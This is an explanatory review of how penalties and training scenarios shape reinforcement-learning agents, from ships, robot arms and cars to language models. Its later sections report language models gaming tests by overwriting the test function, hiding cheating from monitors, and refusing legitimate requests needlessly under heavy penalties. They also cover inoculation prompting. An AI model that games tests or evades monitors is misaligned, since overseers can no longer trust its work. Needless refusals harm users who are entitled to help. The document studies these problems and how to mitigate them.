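The agent trained without penalties practised among the same kind of random obstacles, yet it collided in 77% of the tests. Its varied training scenarios didn't help because the filter steered it around every obstacle during training without any penalty, so it had no incentive to keep clear of them.

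The difference between 94% and 99% is only five episodes, which could be chance. But the risk penalty has a plausible advantage because it starts while the obstacle is still some way off, whereas the filter acts only at the last moment when a collision is still avoidable.

An ordinary agent trained without the filter, using both the risk penalty and a crash penalty, avoided collisions in 98% of similar tests. Early in training, it had crashed in about 40% of its episodes. It seems to have learned little from those crashes and their penalties that it couldn't have learned from the risk penalty alone.

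Vaaler and colleagues report that adapting the reward took only simple tuning. However, they started from a reward that Meyer and colleagues had already designed for such ships, and the filter needs a mathematical model of how the ship moves.

### Keeping clear of larger obstacles

Penalising an agent for getting close to a hazard can also protect it against hazards somewhat worse than those it trained on. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars that the policy couldn't see. The pillars stood in the same place in every episode, apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm, so the policy could learn where they were by trial and error. Their radius was 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in the tests.

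At every step, the arm lost 0.05 points plus its distance from the target in metres. It gained 5 points on arrival and lost 0.2 for each step its hand spent inside a pillar. Hao then added a penalty that starts 80 mm from a pillar's surface. If the hand is d millimetres away, it loses

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

points per step. This is 0 at 80 mm, 0.375 at 40 mm and 1.5 at the surface. Engineers call such a term an artificial potential field, but it isn't potential-based shaping. The arm doesn't get the points back when it moves away from the pillar, so the term changes which path is best.

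The next table compares this reward with three that penalise only contact. Success means reaching the target without touching a pillar.

| Reward | Closest approach in the tests with 30 mm pillars | Success, 30 mm | Success, 40 mm | Success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Contact penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
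| Contact penalty of 0.2 and proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

All four rewards worked about equally well with pillars of the familiar size, where the largest contact penalty cut collisions from 6.5% to 1.0%. But that penalty gave the arm little protection against thicker pillars. With the largest pillars, only two of the ten training runs that used it succeeded at least half the time, compared with all 30 runs that used the proximity penalty.

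The arm receives no contact penalty whether it passes 1 mm or 50 mm from a pillar, and a detour takes time, so the best policy passes close by. The drift makes it worthwhile to leave some room. But once the arm stays more than 15 mm from a pillar's usual surface, the drift can't cause a collision, and a larger penalty does little to encourage a wider path. This probably explains why multiplying the penalty by 50 helped so little. Hao tested only these two larger penalties in detail and accepts that a still larger one might do better.

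The extra room made the path about 19% longer, and in 5.7% of episodes with familiar pillars the arm failed to reach its target. Hao set the weights once, before the main experiments, and then checked how much they mattered. A graded penalty can also be too large or too small. Doubling the weight of the proximity penalty stopped three of ten runs from learning to reach the target, and halving it lowered success with the largest pillars from about 90% to 52%.

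The arm could pass through a pillar and carry on, which a real arm could not. In early trials a collision ended the episode, and without the proximity penalty the arm ended up colliding in every training episode. The incentive to fail early may have caused this. A hand 40 cm from its target loses 0.45 points per step, so if those trials used the same contact penalty of 0.2, the arm lost less than half as many points by colliding as by continuing for one more step. Hao let episodes continue after a collision so that the comparison wouldn't just show a failure to learn. But this meant the arm lost little by touching a pillar, which partly explains why the arm with the smallest penalty did so badly with thick pillars.

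Hao never varied the pillars' size in training, because the experiment tested sizes the arm hadn't encountered. The experiment therefore can't show whether changing the scenarios would have worked as well. If training had included pillars with a radius of 55 mm, a large enough contact penalty would have given the arm a reason to stay at least that far from their centres. The proximity penalty worked without such training because its 80 mm range was much larger than the 25 mm by which the pillars grew. That penalty would not help with a pillar in a new place, because this policy can't detect it.

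### Penalties and difficult drives in one experiment

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) came close to directly comparing penalties for failure with changes to the training scenarios in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They split more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco into 10-second segments. A classifier estimated how likely an existing driving program was to have a collision or near miss in each segment, so the researchers could train cars on all the segments or only on the most difficult ones.

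They also varied what the cars learned from. MGAIL learns only by imitating the recorded driving, SAC learns only from penalties, and the researchers' own method, BC-SAC, combines the two. With the penalties, a car starts losing points when it comes within 1 m of another vehicle, and it loses 1 point per step if the gap closes completely. A similar penalty applies near the edge of the road.

The table gives the share of test segments in which the car collided or left the road, averaged over three training runs.

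| Method | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% of tests | Failures, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | All | 7.28% | 2.48% |
| Imitation only | Hardest 10% | 4.21% | 2.45% |
| Penalties only | All | 5.29% | 6.66% |
| Penalties only | Hardest 10% | 4.33% | 5.60% |
| Imitation and penalties | All | 3.72% | 3.35% |
| Imitation and penalties | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% |

In the hardest tests, a car trained only by imitation, using MGAIL, failed 7.28% of the time. Training it on difficult drives reduced this to 4.21%, while adding penalties and training on all drives reduced it to 3.72%. Using penalties and difficult drives together reduced it to 2.59%, so each change helped even when the other was already in place. The method with penalties also imitates differently from MGAIL, which may account for some of its improvement.

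Over all the tests, however, the cars trained with penalties failed slightly more often than those trained only by imitation. This may be partly because the simulator's other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and don't react, so a car that slows down where the human driver didn't can get hit from behind. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each kind of car. In 15 of the failures with penalties and six of those without, the car was hit by another vehicle because it had strayed from the recorded drive.

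The cars with penalties also made less progress. After training on the hardest 10% of segments, the combined method covered 88% of the distance the human driver had covered, compared with 97% for imitation alone and 71% for penalties alone. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe, but a large one led to more failures.

Training on too narrow a set of difficult scenarios can increase failures. When the combined method trained on only the hardest 1% of segments, its failure rate in the hardest tests rose from 2.59% to 3.61%, though the results varied a lot between runs. That training set had only 40,000 segments, a tenth as many as the hardest 10%.

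When Lu and colleagues also tried replacing the graded penalty with a flat 1-point penalty for each collision or departure from the road, the car failed more often. Their reward, which they describe as simple, had only two terms but still needed adjusting. Results were best when the weights on collisions and on leaving the road were balanced against each other, and when the penalties were balanced against imitation. They chose the training algorithm's settings by grid search, which means trying many combinations.

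### Racing fairly against people

Sony AI's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, shows how much expert work a penalty can require when it is unclear what counts as failure. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues trained it to play a realistic PlayStation racing game (*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). It earned points for progress around the track and for passing opponents, and lost points for leaving the course, hitting walls, losing traction and colliding with other cars.

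Some contact is normal in racing, and human stewards decide who deserves a penalty. The researchers tried to imitate this by penalising the agent according to its share of the blame for a collision. Stewards and test drivers found that the agents drove more aggressively as the researchers modelled blame more precisely. Perhaps the agents learned to cause contact that counted as the other driver's fault under the rules. The researchers eventually penalised every collision regardless of fault and added an extra penalty for those that were probably unacceptable.

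Wurman and colleagues then removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. Without the penalty for leaving the course, the agent stayed within bounds on 90% of laps instead of 98% and was about 0.6 seconds slower per lap. Removing parts of the collision penalty made the agent much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards considered these versions much too unsportsmanlike.

The choice of opponents also affected the agent's behaviour. An agent that raced only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. The researchers tested these versions and those with weaker penalties in the same kind of race and counted questionable collisions. The scale on their chart goes up to 120 collisions for the penalties and 50 for the opponents, so weakening the penalties probably did more harm. The tests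 don't show how the two changes would combine.

Copies of the agent weren't enough as opponents either. A human may brake slightly earlier than expected before a difficult corner, and an agent that has raced only its own copies will run into the back of the human's car. The final version trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and agents from earlier experiments.

Some situations were too rare to learn from in ordinary races. For example, a race may never give the agent a chance to overtake on a long straight using the slipstream, the area of low air resistance behind the car in front. A retired competitive player helped the researchers pick the most important situations on each track, and the agent practised random variations of them throughout training. Its average team score fell from 19.73 to 18.57 points without the slipstream scenarios, and to 14.88 without the reward for passing.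 The slipstream scenarios and the passing reward mainly helped the agent to win, not to avoid collisions.

In 2021 four cars driven by the agent beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52 over three races. Training the agent to drive fast laps alone on one track had taken more than nine days and over 45,000 hours of simulated driving. The project supports Song and Schneider's view that penalties can need expert supervision, but choosing the training scenarios also took an expert.

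### Varying the penalties to vary the traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) relied less on hand-picked situations and more on scale. Its simulator, Gigaflow, fills eight artificial road maps with up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. One neural network controls all of them and learns from all their experience, a method known as self-play. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, describes self-play as an automatic curriculum because the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves.

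Each road user earns points for reaching its goal and loses them for collisions, running red lights, braking too hard and similar faults. The program draws the weights of these terms at random for each road user and gives them to the policy as an input, as Distelzweig and colleagues later did for one of their policies. As a result, some road users drive cautiously, some tend to run red lights, and a few even drive against the traffic. None can see another's weights, so each has to cope with behaviour it can't predict.

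The two methods overlap here, because giving a car a low weight on collisions changes both its own reward and the training scenarios of every car around it. Random weights therefore produce dangerous traffic without anyone having to script it.

After a while, most of the experience is uneventful driving whose outcome the critic predicts well. The training algorithm discards up to 80% of the steps, those where the result was about as good as expected, and learns from the rest. This speeds up training and gives near misses and mistakes a larger share of the updates.

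A full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000. In simulated traffic, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or about 17.5 years of continuous driving.

The researchers then tested the policy in three standard benchmarks without further training. It scored higher in all three than the best earlier systems, even though most of those systems were built for a single benchmark. In one benchmark based on recorded drives, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five cases. In most of the others, either a simulated car had swerved into the policy's car or the scenario had started with a collision already under way. The researchers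 made these judgements themselves, but they published videos of the incidents.

They describe the reward as minimal and credit much of the result to the scale of training. By contrast, *Pictura* (2026), which builds a similar simulator, lists heavy randomisation and carefully shaped rewards among the requirements for robust self-play. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that designers still have to search for the right range of weights, even though they no longer set each one.

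The result may also be hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce it with public software and several changes to the training. The cars showed the intended variety of driving styles but did not perform as well as the originals.

### Legged robots

Falling is an obvious failure for a walking robot, and designers often phase in the penalties for how it moves. Seo and colleagues, for example, applied the stronger penalties only once their humanoids could balance, much as Lu and colleagues used human driving to guide their cars.

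Gilewicz and colleagues varied only the terrain on which their four-legged robots trained, so their results are evidence about changing the training scenarios. The two projects used different robots, tasks and measures of success, so their results don't show whether a robot that falls too often needs a larger penalty or different training terrain.

### New hazards and real machines

An agent can be very reliable with the hazards it trained on and much less so with new ones, even if its reward covers both. Distelzweig and colleagues trained cars by self-play for 100 billion steps, then tested them among cars like themselves and among simple rule-based drivers they hadn't trained with. The cars did worse with the rule-based drivers, and longer training alone didn't close the gap. The gap was larger with a complex reward than with one that covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving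 the road. Penalising collisions teaches a car to avoid the movements that usually lead to them, and those movements depend on how the other drivers behave.

Gigaflow's policy coped better with unfamiliar traffic, probably because its training included so many driving styles. It also did well on maps of real cities, although it had trained only on artificial ones. Still, the benchmarks mostly presented familiar kinds of danger, such as other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, in new arrangements.

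The ships had more trouble in surroundings that differed from those in training. After training with random obstacles, moving ships and currents, the ordinary agent collided in 5% of similar tests. Vaaler and colleagues then trained both kinds of agent for twice as long and tested them in a simulation based on maps of the Trondheim fjord and records of ship traffic. On the easiest of three routes, the ordinary agent collided in 17% of episodes.

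The other agent, which still had the safety filter on, collided in only three of 300 episodes across the three routes. In one of those collisions, another ship turned towards the agent when the filter had predicted that it would sail straight on. On the hardest route, the agent sometimes got stuck among small islands because it had to turn back to get out, which it had rarely needed to do in training. Vaaler and colleagues conclude that the training scenarios have to vary enough to prepare an agent for real conditions.

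Even those tests took place in a simulator, and the recorded ships took no action to avoid a collision. Gran Turismo Sophy is the only one of these agents that faced people in the setting it was built for, because that setting was a video game. The self-driving cars' 3 million km between incidents was measured in simulated traffic, so it can't be taken as a crash rate on real roads. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* names deployment in the Estonian city of Tartu as its long-term goal, but the work it reports is still about finding where the simulated cars fail.

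## Does the same hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model can fail by stating something false, helping with a harmful request, or tampering with a programming test to pass it. Developers can penalise each failure, and the calculations for cars and landers mostly still apply. The main differences are how the training algorithm uses the reward and how reliably anyone can detect a failure.

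The language model is the policy, a prompt is the scenario, and an episode is often a single reply. The reward usually comes at the end. For maths or code, a program compares the answer with a known one or runs tests. Where no program can check the reply, a reward model scores it. The reward model is a second network, trained on pairs of replies to predict which one people prefer.

GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, works without a critic. The model generates several replies to the same prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive result more likely.

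This scaling limits how much a penalty can affect training. Suppose seven of eight replies are wrong and the eighth is "I don't know". After scaling, the abstention gets about 2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 1,000. A single failure therefore can't cause the enormous updates that a rare crash caused for the self-driving car.

A large penalty causes a different problem when a group also contains correct answers. Suppose two replies are correct, two abstain and four are wrong. With a penalty of 1, correct answers get 1.5 after scaling and abstentions get 0.3. With a penalty of 9, the values are 1.1 and 0.9, so the algorithm reinforces correct answers only slightly more than abstentions.

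### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. Calculating the indifference point as for the car's trips shows that answering pays only if the probability p of being right satisfies

p > c/(1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%. Without a penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

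Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2. A model given the threshold can adapt to it, much as Gigaflow's simulated drivers received their penalty weights as an input.

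This proposal applies to tests, but Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a penalty in training in *TruthRL*. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on factual questions accompanied by retrieved documents. They compared two versions of the reward, which both gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a false one and differed only in the reward for abstaining. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

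| | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstaining earns −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The penalty for a false answer discouraged guessing only when abstaining scored better than a false answer. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 cut false answers by 28.9 percentage points, but it also cut correct answers by 7.8 points. If the two trained models knew roughly the same facts, only about one in five of the answers lost to abstaining would have been correct, well below the 50% above which answering earns more reward on average than abstaining.

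Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on one of the question sets. Because of GRPO's scaling, adding a constant to all three rewards or multiplying them by a common factor has no effect on training. Each abstention reward they tried is therefore equivalent to setting abstention to 0 and using a particular penalty for false answers.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty | Answering pays above | Correct | False | Abstained |
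|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the penalty from 1/3 to 1 reduced correct answers only slightly. Raising it from 1 to 3 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and false answers by 3.6 points. That trade is worthwhile only if a false answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

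### Abstaining on everything

Penalising false answers can also make a model stop answering. *KARL* (2026) traces this to groups of replies that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. In these groups, GRPO always makes abstaining more likely. The model can end up abstaining on nearly everything before training has revealed which questions it could learn to answer. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and learning stops.

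The result resembles the parked car, but a smaller penalty is less likely to prevent it. When a group contains no correct answers, the scaling cancels out the size of the penalty, so even a tiny penalty pushes the model towards abstaining.

Some newer methods adjust the reward for abstaining to the model's ability. In *TIAR* (2026), this reward is 1 if all the sampled attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The model still does better to answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, as with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, but it loses more by abstaining on an easy question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, also lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains too often and raises it when the model abstains too rarely.

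Changing the training examples instead of the reward doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Wei and colleagues tested a supervised method, which trains the model to copy given answers. For questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts, the given answer was "I don't know". The trained model then abstained on 91.3% of a set of school maths problems and got only 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining got 84.6% right.

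### Harmful requests and needless refusals

The same calculation applies to refusals. Suppose a model earns 1 point for helping with a legitimate request, 0 for refusing and −c for helping with a harmful one. Refusing earns more on average when the probability that the request is harmful exceeds 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 10% with a penalty of 9 and 1% with a penalty of 99. Among requests just above the 1% threshold, the model refuses about 99 legitimate ones for every harmful one.

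A nurse and a poisoner might ask about a lethal dose in the same words. A higher penalty then prevents more harm only by causing more needless refusals, as with the delivery robot's wet floors. It causes far fewer needless refusals if the model can tell the two requests apart by their wording.

A developer can also penalise needless refusals. If harmful help carries a penalty of 9, subtracting 2 points for refusing a legitimate request raises the risk of harm at which the model starts refusing from 10% to 25%. The car likewise took more risk when it was penalised for parking. These figures describe an ideal learner and don't predict how often a real model will refuse, because that also depends on the training prompts and the accuracy of the judge that scores the replies.

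### Penalising a cheated test

Cheating on a programming test differs from a false answer because the ordinary reward counts it as a success. Suppose cheating always passes the test and earns 1 point, while an honest attempt passes with probability p. A monitor flags a share d of cheats and, by mistake, a share f of honest attempts, and each flag costs λ points. Honest work then scores better if

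λ > (1 − p)/(d − f).

The penalty therefore needs to be larger when the model is weak or the monitor is poor. If the monitor flags honest and dishonest work equally often, no penalty is large enough.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several values of λ on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A monitor reads the model's internal activity as it writes code and gives a score between 0 and 1, and the program subtracts λ times this score from the reward. The next table shows results from one of the paper's training setups, with 16 runs for each value of λ.

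| λ | Cheating, as a share of passing solutions | Honest passes, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The formula fits this pattern. With a nearly perfect monitor and an honest pass rate between 10 and 30%, λ has to exceed roughly 0.7 to 0.9. At λ = 0.5, a detected cheat still earned more than an honest failure. λ = 1 is only slightly above the threshold, which may explain why it worked slowly, though it eventually reduced cheating to zero in a smaller set of longer runs. In another setup, λ = 2 reduced cheating from 85.1% to 2.4%.

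These penalties did not stop the model from solving problems. With strong penalties, 16 to 17% of attempts were honest and passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 3 to 6% without a penalty. But the prompts in Jiang and colleagues' collection told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. Before reinforcement learning, when the model couldn't edit the tests, it took shortcuts in about a fifth of its attempts under such a prompt, compared with about 1% under a neutral prompt.

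Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had much less success in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which used the smaller Qwen3-4B and different monitors. Their model could pass the tests by overwriting the function that ran them, although no prompt encouraged this. Without a penalty, all ten runs ended in cheating, and with an ordinary penalty most still did. Penalties of half the reward for a correct solution had no effect. Stronger ones reduced cheating, but in the harshest setup 40% of runs ended up producing only incorrect answers. Penalising what a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

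Under Wong and colleagues' reward, honesty and cheating can earn similar amounts. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. They simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time, with a penalty of 3 points for each response it flagged. A cheat then averages 0.8 points, while an honest attempt averages 1.25 if the model solves 35% of the problems. The two tie at a solve rate of 20%, which is about the model's initial rate.

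### Easier problems and harder ones

Wong and colleagues also added easier training problems, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Even without a monitor, the share of runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%.

Without a penalty, a guaranteed pass by cheating scores higher than an honest attempt at any problem the model might fail, so easier problems didn't make honesty the better strategy in those runs. The improvement must therefore come from how the model learns. A likely reason is that it earned more rewards for honest solutions before it discovered the trick. On the easy set, cheating started about 70 steps later on average, and doubling the length of those runs changed little. The four-legged robots also did better when their training included easier terrain.

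Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a prompt if every reply earns the same reward, so searching for prompts that it always fails doesn't help. As with the learnability score for robot scenarios, the most useful prompts are those that the model sometimes answers correctly. The search may also leave out a problem that the model has only cheated on, if the grader counts the cheated test as a pass.

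### Asking for the behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting changes the wording of the training prompts instead of the difficulty of the problems. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour, such as asking for code that works only on the given tests, and left them out when they used the trained model. In four settings with supervised training, the model learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of its ability. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training also reduced it more when used in training.

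The idea is to link cheating to an instruction that users won't normally give, while keeping the reward for cheating the same. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the trigger for the harmful behaviour outside the prompts the model normally sees. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) asks the model to cheat at every opportunity because this helps the developers find weaknesses in their tests.

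*Countdown-Code* (2026) tried the method in reinforcement learning on two small models. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training but almost never after the added sentence was removed. However, a model that cheats on almost every training problem presumably gets little practice at solving them honestly.

Anthropic applied inoculation to reinforcement learning in its production environments in November 2025. The company is concerned about more than test scores, because a model that learns to cheat can start misbehaving in unrelated ways. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train two of its 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also notes that inoculation only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning, and it cites work suggesting that part of the benefit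 comes from training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content.

The link to the training prompt can also be a weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models still misbehave under some system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), even harmless ones. Removing the original request therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will stop.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a training term that discourages the model from changing how it predicts the words of the prompt, while leaving its replies free to change. The prompts and the reward stay the same. In three tasks, this kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training. The term is a kind of penalty, but it doesn't require anyone to detect a cheat.

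### Graders that make mistakes

A simulator records directly whether a lander has crashed, but a language model's grader has to judge whether an answer is false or a reply is harmful. A larger penalty makes the grader's mistakes more damaging.

Wei and colleagues saw this when they replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model then answered no questions correctly, answered 3.6% falsely and abstained on the rest. The checker probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so abstaining looked like the better choice even when the model knew the answer. Reducing the penalty would not have corrected the checker's errors.

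Developers can search for a reward model's failures, just as genetic curriculum searches for a robot's. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a reward model's scores to find replies it scored wrongly. To find good replies with low scores, they took a model trained to give good replies and, at each step, chose from the likely next words the one that the reward model scored lowest. They reversed the procedure to find bad replies with high scores, then added the corrected examples to the reward model's training data.

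They generated variations of only 5% of the original training pairs. On average, the retrained reward models were more accurate on replies altered by padding, repetition, capitalisation or misspelling, and about as accurate as before on ordinary replies. This makes the reward model more reliable before a language model trains on its scores, but the search covers only replies whose quality the developers can already establish by other means.
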